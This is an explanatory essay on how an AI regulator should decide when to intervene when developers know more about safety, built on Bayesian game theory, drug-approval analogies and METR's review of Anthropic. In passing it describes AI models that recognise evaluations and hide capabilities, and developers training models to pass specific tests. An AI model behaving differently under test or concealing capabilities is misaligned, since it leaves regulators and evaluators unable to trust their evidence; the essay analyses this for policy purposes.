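# When a regulator should intervene if only the AI developer knows how safe its system is

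## What the developer knows, what the regulator knows, and how a game represents it

A regulator of advanced AI has to decide whether a company may develop or release a system, but the company usually knows more about how dangerous the system is. Economists call this gap an information asymmetry. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, represents it as a *Bayesian game*, in which at least one player has private information and the others assign probabilities to what it might be. In this model, the regulator has to decide how high the probability that a system is unsafe must be to justify intervening, and how to estimate that probability when much of its evidence comes from the company it regulates.

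### One case of the gap

In the autumn of 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent about 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a newsletter post by thezvi that quotes METR at length, the researchers saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute figures and internal staff surveys, and held about 15 interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR then gave Anthropic a report of roughly 100 pages, which Anthropic had the right to redact.

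The public version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives METR's conclusions but omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic redacted that evidence, describing the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. In a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defended them as protecting commercially sensitive material and keeping other companies from getting information that could speed up their progress. The second reason is serious, since publication could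 add to the danger under study, but a careless developer could give the same reason.

METR is not a regulator and was invited in, so a government agency without an invitation would start with less information. Anthropic does not always redact. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under terms that let the company veto or cut anything, and it cut nothing. But that review relied solely on the company's internal risk report. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, also had no important redactions beyond those METR flagged in the text. The heaviest redactions covered the most commercially sensitive subject, how a leading company improves its models.

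A regulator who relied only on Anthropic's public risk reports could have worried too much after reading the February report and too little after reading the August one. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of the February report that dealt with AI automating research. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but found the report's evidence inadequate to establish this. Among other faults, Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as a negative one. METR would likely have disagreed with the conclusion on that evidence alone, but changed its view because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model. For the August report, METR read a private version alongside the public one and found that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration under way, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.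 In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### The safety margin

A regulator would most like to know the system's *safety margin*, which is how far its safeguards exceed or fall short of what is needed to prevent serious harm. The system is safe if the margin is positive and unsafe if it is negative. Neither the protection needed nor the protection the safeguards provide is directly observable. The protection needed depends on what the model can do, what it tends to do, and who can use it. The protection provided depends on how well the safeguards hold up against misuse and malfunction that may not have happened yet. Both change as models improve, so the pace of research at Anthropic matters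 to a regulator.

*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) formally models something similar to the margin. Each provider's service has a true score on some measure, such as accuracy or fairness, and complies if that score is above a pass mark. The distance between the score and the pass mark is the margin on that one measure. Even then, the regulator cannot observe the true score. It has only black-box access, meaning it can query the system but not see inside, so it estimates the score from a finite sample, and a model that fails on one sample may pass on another.

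Bigger samples reduce that noise but do little about a model that behaves differently under test. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists, among the limits of its own assessment, that its models might have stronger covert capabilities or recognise evaluations more often than the company believes, and that relevant capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. Anthropic has these doubts despite full access to its models. An outsider shares them and has others, because the most capable systems may not be available to test. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three unreleased models, whose training runs ended between July and October 2026, that METR knew only by codenames. Evidence about such systems also passes through the company before it reaches outsiders. Anthropic had an instance of its Mythos 5 model check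 a draft risk assessment against internal records. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* recounts that the review criticised the company for fully redacting an incident that it ranked among the most informative about its models' alignment.

The developer does not know its margin exactly either. Much of the evidence that Anthropic redacted had several plausible readings, and METR reported significant uncertainty about it among both Anthropic's researchers and its own. But the developer's estimate is better than the regulator's, which is enough to create the problem. The simplest game assumes that the developer knows for certain whether its margin is positive. A more realistic version would give the developer a private, imperfect signal of the margin, but would require more algebra.

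### The pieces of the game

The game has two *players*, a developer and a regulator. A player's *type* is what it privately knows. The developer's type is either safe (positive margin) or unsafe (negative margin). The regulator has no private information, so it has only one type. The *prior*, p, is the probability that the developer's type is unsafe, before anyone has seen the evidence in question.

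Each player also has a set of *actions*. The developer can seek release or hold back, and can publish evidence or withhold it. The regulator can allow the system or intervene. *Intervention* means any act that stops, delays or restricts development or release. Each combination of types and actions gives each player a *payoff*, expressed as a number.

Some invented figures make this concrete. Let B, the benefit lost by stopping a safe system, be 1, and let H, the harm from allowing an unsafe one, be 20. A third quantity, e, is the share of that harm which intervention prevents; take it to be 1, so that intervention works completely. The regulator's payoffs, counted as losses from the best outcome in each column, are then:

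| | Developer is safe | Developer is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator allows | 0 | −20 |
| Regulator intervenes | −1 | 0 |

Suppose the developer earns 1 from release and bears one fortieth of any harm. If it releases an unsafe system that causes harm of 20, it bears 0.5 of that harm and still gains 0.5 overall, while society as a whole loses heavily. If the developer bore all the harm, it would hold back an unsafe system without being told to, and the regulator would have little to do. Private knowledge therefore causes trouble only when the developer's interests conflict with society's.

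Such a game is hard to solve because the regulator's choice depends on its beliefs about the developer, the developer's choice depends on its beliefs about the regulator's beliefs, and so on without end. The economist John Harsanyi solved this problem in three papers of 1967 and 1968, *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players*, by adding an opening move by chance. Before play starts, chance draws each player's type from a probability distribution that all the players know, and each player sees only its own type. In the example, chance makes the developer unsafe with probability p, and only the developer learns the result. The regulator then knows the game but not the outcome of its first move, a problem that ordinary game theory could already handle.

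The construction separates three points in time. At the *ex ante* stage, before types are drawn, nobody knows any type. At the *interim* stage, each player knows its own type and has only probabilities for the others. At the *ex post* stage, all types are known. A legislature writing a rule for developers who do not yet exist is close to the ex ante stage, while an agency reviewing a developer's application is at the interim stage. The construction usually also assumes a *common prior*, which means that all players start from the same probabilities and differ only because of what they have since observed. Many people reject this assumption for novel technologies.

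### From evidence to action

Evidence moves the prior to a *posterior*, the probability of "unsafe" after updating by Bayes' rule. If a piece of evidence E has probability P(E | unsafe) when the system is unsafe and P(E | safe) when it is safe, then

P(unsafe | E) = p · P(E | unsafe) / [p · P(E | unsafe) + (1 − p) · P(E | safe)].

The *likelihood ratio*, P(E | unsafe) divided by P(E | safe), determines how much evidence E changes a given prior. For example, a regulator might start with a 2% probability that a system is unsafe and use a test that raises an alarm for 60% of unsafe systems and 20% of safe ones. An alarm has a ratio of 3 and raises the probability from 2% to about 5.8%. A pass has a ratio of one half (40% against 80%) and lowers the probability from 2% to about 1%.

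A player's *best response* is the action with the highest expected payoff, given the player's beliefs and what the other players do. With the payoffs in the table, the regulator's best response changes from allowing to intervening at a *belief threshold*, p*, of 1/21, a little under 5%. An alarm from this rather poor test would therefore justify intervention, even though the system would still very probably be safe.

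A *strategy* assigns an action to each type that a player might have. In a *Bayesian Nash equilibrium*, every type of every player makes a best response to the others' strategies, so none can gain by changing its action alone. Without the test, and with the prior still at 2%, both types of developer seek release because both profit from it, so the regulator learns nothing from an application. It expects to lose 0.4 (2% of 20) by allowing release and 0.98 (98% of 1) by intervening, so it allows release. This is a *pooling* equilibrium, in which unsafe developers act like safe ones, and here every unsafe system is released. In a *separating* equilibrium, the two types act differently and so reveal themselves.

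When one player moves first and the other reacts, Bayesian Nash equilibrium is too permissive because it allows threats that nobody would carry out. For example, a regulator might vow to stop any developer that withholds its internal data. If every developer believes the vow and complies, the regulator never has to act on it, so the vow doesn't make the regulator worse off. But if one developer refuses and the regulator still puts the probability of "unsafe" at 2%, stopping the system is the worse choice, and the regulator will back down.

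*Perfect Bayesian equilibrium* adds two requirements. First, the regulator must have a stated belief at every point where it might have to act, and its action there must be a best response given that belief. Second, the belief must follow from Bayes' rule wherever the developer's strategy gives the observation some chance of occurring. The vow can then be part of an equilibrium only if a refusal would push the regulator's belief above 1/21. In an equilibrium where nobody refuses, Bayes' rule cannot determine the belief after a refusal (the formula divides zero by zero), so the modeller has to argue for it on other grounds. That argument can be hard to make, as McCandlish's reasons for redacting show, because safe developers have trade secrets too. Trade secrets are a weaker reason to refuse, though, when a regulator asks for data in confidence, since rivals then learn nothing.

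A regulator with *commitment* power can avoid this difficulty because it can bind itself in advance to a rule it might later prefer to break.

### Hidden type and hidden action

So far, chance has fixed the margin before the regulator gets involved. This is a *hidden type* problem, or adverse selection, in which the regulator wants to find out which kind of developer it faces. In a *hidden action* problem, or moral hazard, the developer chooses how much to spend on safety, the regulator cannot observe that spending, and the margin depends partly on it.

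Using the same invented figures, suppose spending on safeguards cuts the probability of an unsafe system from 10% to 2%. That reduction is worth 1.6 to society (8% of the harm of 20), but only 0.04 to a developer that bears a fortieth of the harm. If the safeguards cost more than that, the developer will skip them. Better tests of finished systems would help the regulator tell safe systems from unsafe ones, but the developer will pay for the safeguards only if its own payoff depends on them, through liability, fines or the prospect of a refusal.

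Real cases mix the two. The margins of Anthropic's unreleased models were already fixed when METR arrived, but the company chooses how fast to build the next ones, and outsiders can barely observe that choice. KSL notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly urged the industry to slow down while METR was at work. Anyone could read his appeal, but estimating the company's actual pace took weeks of access to internal data.

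Both problems make a regulator's uncertainty about a developer different from uncertainty about nature. An engineer who sizes a dike can estimate floods from past records because the engineer's calculations don't affect the river, whereas a developer reads the regulator's rule and adjusts to it. Suppose that unsafe developers learn what triggers the test above and train their systems until the alarm sounds for only 20% of them, the same rate as for safe ones. The likelihood ratio drops from 3 to 1, and an alarm leaves the regulator's estimate at its initial 2%. Singh and colleagues describe a subtler manoeuvre: under some rules, a provider with two models that each fail the requirement can pass by switching between them at random, without improving either. The regulator therefore cannot rely only on past data for the probabilities in Bayes' rule, since they depend on what developers do once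 the regulation is in force.

This way of thinking has produced four answers to the regulator's problem. The regulator can judge each case by expected harm, commit in advance to a standard of evidence, design rules under which the developer gains by revealing what it knows, or adopt rules that need no agreed probabilities. Proponents of these answers disagree about whether the regulator and developer can share a prior, what the payoffs are, and how much weight the available evidence deserves.

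## Intervening when expected harm outweighs the cost

Judging each case by expected harm is the most direct of the four answers. The regulator estimates the probability that the system is unsafe, compares the expected loss from allowing it with the expected loss from intervening, and chooses the option with the smaller loss. Much of the theory comes from medicine, where a doctor who is unsure of a diagnosis has to decide whether to treat.

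### The threshold

Let p be the regulator's current probability of "unsafe", after it has updated on all the evidence it has. If it allows the system, it suffers the harm H with probability p, so its expected loss is pH. If it intervenes, it can lose in two ways. With probability 1 − p the system was safe, and society loses the benefit B. With probability p the system was unsafe, and the part of the harm that intervention fails to prevent, (1 − e)H, still occurs. The regulator should therefore intervene when

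pH > (1 − p)B + p(1 − e)H.

Subtracting p(1 − e)H from both sides leaves peH > (1 − p)B, which compares the expected harm prevented with the expected benefit lost. Solving for p gives the belief threshold:

p* = B / (B + eH).

With B = 1 and H = 20, the threshold is 1/21, or 4.8%, if intervention works completely (e = 1). If it prevents only half the harm, perhaps because a rival soon releases a similar system, the threshold rises to 1/11, or 9.1%. The less harm an intervention would prevent, the more certain the regulator must be that the system is dangerous before ordering it. Only the ratio of B to eH matters, so the regulator doesn't need to assign a monetary value to either, though people who disagree about the ratio will also disagree about the threshold, p*.

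Doctors use the same formula. *The threshold model revisited* is about the probability of disease at which a doctor should be indifferent between treating and not treating. The harm of treating a healthy patient replaces B, and the benefit of treating a sick one replaces eH.

As *Rational decision making in medicine* puts it, evidence lies on a continuum while the decision is categorical. The regulator's belief can change gradually, but its action switches from allowing to intervening at p*. In the running example with e = 1, as p goes from 0 to 1, the expected loss from allowing rises linearly from 0 to 20, and the expected loss from intervening falls linearly from 1 to 0. The lines cross at p* = 1/21, where both losses are about 0.95. Because the two losses are equal there, small errors near the threshold add little to the expected loss. A regulator that allows a system at 5.8%, one percentage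 point above the threshold, expects to lose only 0.21 more than if it had intervened. One that allows a system at 20% expects to lose 4 instead of 0.8.

Partial restrictions give the regulator a step between allowing a system freely and stopping it. Suppose that restricting a system to vetted customers gives up a fifth of the benefit and prevents half the harm. Of the three options, restriction then has the smallest expected loss when p is between about 2% and 7.4%. The regulator would allow the system freely below that range and stop it above.

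The case for this approach is strong because the regulator always takes the action with the lower expected loss, given what it believes. Averaged over all the beliefs the evidence might produce, no other rule using the same evidence can have a lower expected loss. A regulator that waits for proof of danger will allow some systems with a 20% chance of being dangerous, and one that insists on proof of safety will stop some with a 1% chance. Both will have higher losses on average. The approach also sets the burden of proof as a number, and officials who disagree about a case can check whether they disagree about p, B, H or e.

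The one condition is that the evidence must be the same whichever rule the regulator follows, which may not hold if unsafe developers can imitate safe ones.

### When the margin is a matter of degree

So far we have treated a system as either safe or unsafe, but safeguards can fall short by a little or by a lot. The safety margin m is negative when they fall short. In that case, the regulator's net gain from intervening is the harm it prevents, while if m is positive, the net gain is negative and equal in size to the benefit it gives up. The regulator should intervene when its expected net gain, given its beliefs about m, is above zero.

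In practice a regulator would like a single cutoff, such as a test score below which it always intervenes. Two conditions together guarantee that one exists. The first is *single crossing*, which means that as the margin rises, the net gain from intervening changes sign at most once, from positive to negative. *Testing Single Crossing Property with Stochastic Choice Data* (2025) defines it generally as the condition that anyone who prefers a higher action in one state also prefers it in every higher state. Here the higher action is allowing the system, and a higher state is a larger margin. The second condition is the *monotone likelihood ratio property*, which requires that for any two margins, the ratio of a score's probability under the larger margin to its probability under the smaller one rises with the score. A better score is then always evidence of a larger margin.

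Either condition can fail. Suppose a developer's security is so poor that thieves already have copies of its most dangerous model. Stopping the release would still have a cost but would prevent almost no harm, so the regulator should stop systems with moderately bad margins and do something else about the worst. The condition on evidence fails if some models recognise tests and hide what they can do. An excellent score might then be a sign of greater danger than a good one, and a simple pass mark would approve the wrong systems.

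Even where a single cutoff exists, the regulator should base its decision on expected harm rather than on the probability of "unsafe" alone. Expected harm is that probability multiplied by the average harm if the system is unsafe. At a probability of 5%, intervening has an expected cost of 0.95. If an unsafe system would cause a harm of 5, the expected harm from allowing it is 0.25, so the regulator should allow it. If the harm would be 50, the expected harm is 2.5 and the regulator should intervene. In the formula for p*, the average harm replaces H.

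New evidence can move the probability that a system is unsafe and the average harm if it is unsafe in opposite directions. Suppose a regulator gives a 3.6% probability to a slight shortfall in safety, with a harm of 5, and a 0.4% probability to a severe one, with a harm of 155. The total probability of "unsafe" is 4%, and the average harm if unsafe is 20. Allowing the system has an expected cost of 0.80 and intervening 0.96, so the regulator allows it. Then comes a finding that is a quarter as likely under a slight shortfall as under a positive margin, but twice as likely under a severe shortfall. The probability of "unsafe" drops to 1.7%, which would reassure a regulator that tracked only that number. But the expected cost of allowing the system rises to about 1.3, against 0.98 for intervening, so the regulator should now stop it.

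### Investigating first

Regulators can often pay for more evidence before they decide. Doctors can likewise order a test before deciding on treatment, and Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, derived two thresholds for when they should. If the probability of disease is below the "testing" threshold, the doctor should neither test nor treat. If it is above the "test-treatment" threshold, the doctor should treat without testing. Between the two, the doctor should test and act on the result.

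Suppose a perfect test adds 0.2 to the regulator's loss, and e = 1 again. The regulator always makes the right choice after the test, so its total loss is 0.2 whatever the value of p. Testing is better than allowing when 20p > 0.2, or p is above 1%, and better than intervening when 1 − p > 0.2, or p is below 80%. The regulator should therefore allow the system below 1%, test between 1% and 80%, and intervene without a test above 80%. The old threshold of 4.8% is well inside the testing range, so it no longer affects the decision. At 5%, for example, a regulator with such a test should use it before intervening.

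The range is this wide partly because no harm occurs during testing. If the system stays in use and 2% of the harm occurs during testing, the expected cost of testing is 0.2 + 0.4p. The lower threshold barely changes, but the upper one falls to about 57%. If a fifth of the harm occurs during testing, the upper threshold falls to 16%, and a slow investigation becomes hard to justify for a system that already looks unsafe.

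Suspending the system during the test avoids much of this problem. Suppose suspension loses a tenth of the benefit of a safe system and prevents all harm until the result arrives. If 2% of the harm would otherwise occur during testing, the regulator should test with the system in use when the probability that it is unsafe is below 20%, suspend it and test between 20% and about 78%, and intervene outright only above that. An agency that can ban a system but not suspend it would lack the best option over most of the range of probabilities.

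A test is worth paying for only if its result could change the regulator's decision. At a prior of 2%, a perfect test saves the regulator 0.4 on average, which is twice its cost here. The poor test from the previous section saves only about 0.04.

### Irreversible choices and the value of waiting

Comparing the expected harm, pH, with the cost of intervening treats the decision as final. But a regulator that delays a system can still allow it next year, whereas nobody can recall a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) once the developer has published them. If the regulator expects to learn more soon, delay has an advantage that the comparison leaves out, because the regulator can still decide either way once it has the new information.

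*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) shows in a two-period model that the size and even the direction of the effect depend on how the regulator learns. Adoption yields a benefit b and may cause damage d. Without learning, the regulator should allow adoption if the probability of damage is below b/d. In this model the benefit arrives even when the damage does, so in the running example d is 21 and the cutoff is again 1/21. The table shows the cutoffs, assuming that the second period counts for 90% as much as the first and that laboratory work, where available, detects half of all unsafe systems in one period.

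| How the regulator learns | Release is reversible | Release is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| From the system in use | Allow below 8.7% | Allow fully only below 2.6% |
| From laboratory work | Allow below 4.8% | Allow below 3.3% |

When release is reversible and only use can reveal the danger, the regulator should accept an expected loss at first, because it can withdraw a harmful system and keep a safe one. Its cutoff is (1 + δ)b/(d + δb), where δ is the weight on the second period. (Gans prints a minus sign in the denominator, but the algebra in the proof gives a plus.) If the regulator cannot undo a release, the same experiment can leave it stuck with a harmful system, so it should release in stages. At exactly 4.8%, for instance, half of full adoption is best. Laboratory learning gives no reason to release early, and it gives a reason to wait when release is irreversible.

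Only one of the four cutoffs is more permissive than the simple rule. It is the least suited to catastrophic risk, because the regulator learns by letting the harm happen. Gans mainly has less extreme harms in mind, such as job losses, misinformation and cybersecurity threats, and learning from use is a reasonable policy for those.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study the opposite case, in which society learns simply because time passes without a disaster. In their model, each sector of the economy should adopt a new technology once the immediate gain in output exceeds the expected loss from being stuck with it. That loss depends on the chance of a disaster, the chance that the sector cannot switch back, and the damage and lost output that would follow. If every sector could always switch back, the loss would be zero. The planner is risk-neutral,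 so all the caution comes from irreversibility. Adoption should then be gradual and speed up as a disaster comes to seem less likely. When damages are large and grow with the technology's capabilities, a faster-growing technology should be adopted more slowly, because the possible damage also grows faster and a short delay matters less to the long-run benefits.

A regulator's decision should also depend on how confident it is in its estimate of harm. *Protection without Capture* (Carpenter, 2004) models the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as an agency that updates its estimate of a drug's danger as trials proceed and chooses when to approve. Approval is irreversible because a later recall would not restore the agency's reputation. The agency should therefore approve only when the estimated danger falls below a threshold. This threshold starts out stricter than the point where benefits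 equal costs, and loosens towards that point as uncertainty shrinks. If two drugs have the same estimated danger, the agency can be right to approve the one whose estimate is more certain and keep studying the other.

This gives familiar firms an advantage. Carpenter finds that companies that have submitted many products can expect quicker approval than an unknown rival, sometimes even with a somewhat worse safety record, although the agency does not intend to favour them. An AI regulator that followed the same logic would probably approve systems from large established laboratories faster than those from newcomers, and outsiders might mistake this for corruption.

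The principle of minimising expected loss still holds. Waiting is one more action, and the regulator can include its later decisions when it calculates the expected loss from waiting. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, show that it can do this without binding itself in advance. In their model, the regulator caps the technology at the level it would choose if it were in charge and had only its own information, and it revises the cap as it learns. They prove that this policy gives the best worst-case guarantee across all the ways a better-informed firm might learn and a wide range of preferences the firm might have. If there are finitely many levels of technology, it is also the only policy with this guarantee that the regulator would never want to abandon later.

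That is the best theoretical support for acting on current belief, but it makes a generous assumption. In the model, the regulator's knowledge depends only on how far the technology has scaled up and how much time has passed. The firm may know more, but it cannot reduce or distort the evidence that reaches the regulator. Anthropic's right to redact METR's report shows how easily this assumption can fail.

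In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) also points out that a delay protects people only if safety researchers use it well, and nobody has measured how productive their research is. His scenario uses judgments from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, including a 75% probability of catastrophe if a company develops its most advanced systems at full speed over 18 months. To keep the risk below a ceiling of roughly 1% a month, safety research has to halve the danger from the final model almost six times. At the assumed productivity, this takes at least 17 months, even if the company devotes all its computing power to safety. At half that productivity, it takes about 34 months, more than the 30 that the scenario allows before a rival might catch up. These figures are illustrations, not forecasts. Models already in use also remain dangerous during a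 pause. For a regulator considering a delay, e could therefore be close to 1 or quite small, and p* would change accordingly.

### What the calculation looks like for drugs

Drug approval is one of the few cases where researchers have done the whole calculation with real data. By convention, a trial's pass mark gives an ineffective drug a 2.5% chance of passing, whatever the disease. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) calculated what chance would minimise expected harm to patients for 25 of the most lethal diseases in the United States.

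An earlier version by Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), under the same title, sets out the method in full. The trial randomly assigns half the patients to the new drug and half to a placebo or existing treatment. Before the trial, the drug is assumed to be equally likely to have a modest benefit (an eighth of a standard deviation on whatever the trial measures) or to have no benefit and harmful side effects. Harm is measured on a scale from 0 (full health) to 1 (death). Approving an ineffective drug counts as a harm of 0.07 per patient, a figure taken from national data on the adverse effects of medical treatment. Rejecting an effective drug counts as a harm per patient equal to the average severity of the disease. The calculation also includes harm to patients during the trial and harm from the delay that a larger trial imposes on everyone else. It then finds the trial size and pass mark with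 the lowest expected harm.

| Disease | Severity | Best chance of approving an ineffective drug | Patients in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 1,300 |
| Ischemic heart disease | 0.12 | 3.3% | 2,028 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 2,414 |

The usual 2.5% threshold was too strict for 20 of the 25 diseases and too lax for the other five, including diabetes and breast cancer. The 2019 version gives threshold ranges of 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer.

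These percentages give the chance that an ineffective drug will pass its trial, whereas p* is a threshold for the probability, once the results are in, that the drug is ineffective. The same harms and lost benefits determine p*. For pancreatic cancer, B is 0.71 and H is 0.07, so the agency should reject a drug only if it is more than 91% likely to be ineffective. For prostate cancer, the threshold is about 42%. In the AI example, it is 4.8% because the harm from a wrong approval is 20 times the benefit lost by a wrong refusal.

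The exact results are sensitive to the assumptions. If the prior probability that a pancreatic cancer drug works is 60% instead of 50%, the optimal chance of approving an ineffective one rises from 27.9% to 51.2%. The harm assigned to rejecting an effective drug also seems too high, since it equals the whole burden of the disease although the drug's assumed benefit is modest. Assigning less harm would lower the figures for the deadliest diseases. These assumptions matter less for the general finding that a single standard of evidence will be too strict for some diseases and too lax for others.

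An AI regulator would find the same method harder to use. It has no national statistics on catastrophes caused by AI from which to estimate H, and it cannot run a randomised trial of a catastrophe. A developer, unlike a drug, can also adjust to the pass mark.

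## How developers respond to a threshold they can foresee

The main objection to judging each case by expected harm is that unsafe developers can work out the threshold and try to look just safe enough to pass. This can weaken the regulator's evidence, and in the small game below it makes the evidence useless.

### A safety report that unsafe developers can imitate

Suppose B = 1, H = 20 and e = 1 as before, so the threshold is still 1/21, but 10% of developers are unsafe. Each developer knows its own type and may file a favourable safety report. Filing is free for a safe developer, whose ordinary test results already support the report. An unsafe developer has to spend 0.2 to produce one, perhaps by training its model to do well on the specific tests. Both types gain 1 if the regulator allows the system. For simplicity, the developer bears none of the harm.

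Without reports, the regulator would block every developer, because its average loss would be 0.9 from blocking (90% of 1) and 2 from allowing (10% of 20).

When developers file reports, the outcome is stable only if unsafe developers file just some of the time and the regulator allows just some filers. Game theorists call this a *mixed* equilibrium. If only safe developers filed, a report would prove that a system was safe and the regulator would allow every filer, so an unsafe developer could spend 0.2 on a report to gain 1. If every developer filed, a report would carry no information. The regulator would still put the probability that a system was unsafe at 10% and block all filers, so unsafe developers would stop filing.

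To find the two rates, let a be the probability that the regulator allows a filer. An unsafe developer that files expects to gain a − 0.2. If it doesn't file it gets nothing, because every safe developer files and the regulator can infer that a developer without a report is unsafe. The developer is willing to do either only if the two payoffs are equal, so a = 0.2. The regulator, for its part, is willing to allow some filers and block others only if a filer's probability of being unsafe is exactly at the threshold. If a share q of unsafe developers file, Bayes' rule requires

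0.1q / (0.1q + 0.9) = 1/21,

which gives q = 0.45. Safe developers always file, since a free report gives them a 20% chance of approval and they have none without it. No player can do better by changing its strategy alone. Out of 1,000 developers, the results are:

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| All developers | 900 | 100 |
| File a report | 900 | 45 |
| Allowed | 180 | 9 |
| Blocked | 720 | 91 |
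| Regulator's loss | 720 | 180 |

The total loss is 900, or 0.9 per developer, the same as if the regulator blocked everyone. The regulator does learn something from the reports, since a developer that files one has a 4.8% chance of being unsafe, down from 10%. But unsafe developers file just often enough to bring that probability to the threshold, where the regulator expects to lose as much by allowing a system as by blocking it. Only safe developers benefit, because the regulator now allows a fifth of them.

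Harsanyi showed in 1973 that a mixed equilibrium does not require anyone to decide at random. If officials differ slightly in how they value benefits and harms, and developers cannot tell which official they will get, developers can face a 20% chance of being allowed even when each official has a firm view. A regulator would do better if it could commit to allowing slightly fewer than 20% of filers. Only safe developers would then file, but the regulator would be tempted to allow them all.

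Making reports harder to fake does not help this regulator unless faking one costs as much as approval is worth. If an unsafe developer had to spend 0.8 instead of 0.2 to fake a report, the regulator would allow 80% of filers, and unsafe developers would still file 45% of the time. The regulator would block fewer safe systems (a loss of 0.18 instead of 0.72) but allow more unsafe ones (0.72 instead of 0.18), so its total loss would still be 0.9. If faking cost more than 1, no unsafe developer would file, so the regulator could tell the two types apart and its loss would fall to zero.

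The objection is much weaker when the regulator has good evidence of its own. Suppose it also has a test that developers cannot influence, which raises an alarm for 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones. Suppose too that developers must file their reports before they see the result. With the test alone, the regulator's expected loss is 0.29. When it uses the reports as well, only 5% of developers of unsafe systems find it worth filing, and the loss falls to 0.10. With the poor test from the first section, the reports still gain the regulator nothing.

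### A second equilibrium, and how to choose between them

The game without the test has one other equilibrium, in which nobody files and the regulator blocks everyone. A safe developer has no reason to file if the regulator would block it anyway. The regulator would block a developer that unexpectedly filed if it believed the probability that the developer was unsafe was above 1/21, and Bayes' rule cannot exclude that belief because nobody files in this equilibrium.

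Game theorists have proposed several restrictions on such beliefs. The best known is the *intuitive criterion*, which In-Koo Cho and David Kreps published in 1987. Under it, the regulator should not attribute an unexpected report to a type of developer that could not gain from filing even from the most favourable response. Here the criterion rules out neither type, since a safe developer could gain 1 and an unsafe one 0.8. A stricter condition, called D1, compares how likely approval must be for each type to gain from filing. Any chance is enough for a safe developer, while an unsafe one needs more than 20%. Under D1 the regulator should therefore attribute the report to a safe developer and allow the system. Safe developers would then start to file, and the equilibrium without reports would no longer hold.

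D1 thus selects the mixed equilibrium, but it requires the regulator to draw a subtle inference from an event it never expected. If the regulator stayed at its prior of 10%, it would continue to block, and developers would continue not to file. The regulator's loss is 0.9 in both equilibria, so it has little reason to try to change the outcome. Safe developers would prefer the equilibrium with reports.

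### Which firms benefit from the regulator's mistakes

Drug companies produce evidence through trials that can fail in public, so they cannot simply buy a favourable result. *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* (Carpenter and Ting, 2007) models this situation with a regulator that knows less than the firm and can only veto what the firm submits. The firm has one product, and only the firm knows whether it is strong or weak. The firm can run up to two experiments, each of which costs money and ends in a success or failure that everyone sees. It can submit the product, at a further cost, or withdraw it. Both prefer better products, but the regulator has a higher standard because a firm can profit from a mediocre drug.

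In an invented example, a firm with a strong product knows as much as if it had seen 3 successes in 8 earlier trials, and a firm with a weak product as if it had seen 2. The regulator wants an expected success rate of at least 0.39, which neither product meets at first. One public success raises the strong product's expected rate to 4/9, or 0.44, and the weak one's to 3/9, or 0.33. The weak product needs a second success to meet the standard, which would bring it to 4/10, or 0.40. After one success, the regulator would like to approve the strong product and reject the weak one, but it sees the same single success in both cases.

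As with the safety reports, firms with weak products submit just often enough to leave the regulator indifferent between approving and rejecting. Carpenter and Ting find that the average quality of approved products is often exactly the regulator's minimum standard. The regulator can deter the worst submissions but cannot screen out products that are slightly too weak, so it sometimes approves weak products and sometimes rejects strong ones. It would make neither mistake if it knew what the firm knows and could run the experiments itself.

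Which firms benefit from wrong approvals depends on how long they have experimented. Large, experienced firms can usually run experiments more cheaply. After a single success, a firm with a weak product can either submit it at once or pay for another experiment, which might make the product good enough. Cheap experiments make it more attractive to continue, so the regulator can approve more early submissions without tempting every firm with a weak product to submit. As a result, it approves more products from large firms, including more weak products.

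After a failure followed by a success, costs have the opposite effect. A firm with a weak product runs a second experiment after a failure only if its chance of approval justifies the cost of that experiment and a submission. When experiments cost more, the regulator can approve a larger share of these submissions before weak firms find it worth continuing. Small firms then get more approvals, including more wrong ones. If costs are high enough, every weak firm gives up after an initial failure, so none of these submissions is for a weak product.

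The table shows the share of submissions that end in a wrong approval. It continues the invented example, with a submission cost of 0.2 and 30% of products strong.

| Cost of one experiment | Submitted after one success | Submitted after a failure, then a success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 (large firm) | 39.1% | 6.8% |
| 0.006 (small firm) | 38.3% | 7.6% |

The differences are small and go in opposite directions. Wrong rejections follow the reverse pattern, with small firms suffering more of them when experimentation is short and large firms when it is long. A higher cost of submission makes a submission more credible, which raises the approval rate and with it the number of wrong approvals. Raising the cost of a fake report from 0.2 to 0.8 has the same effect.

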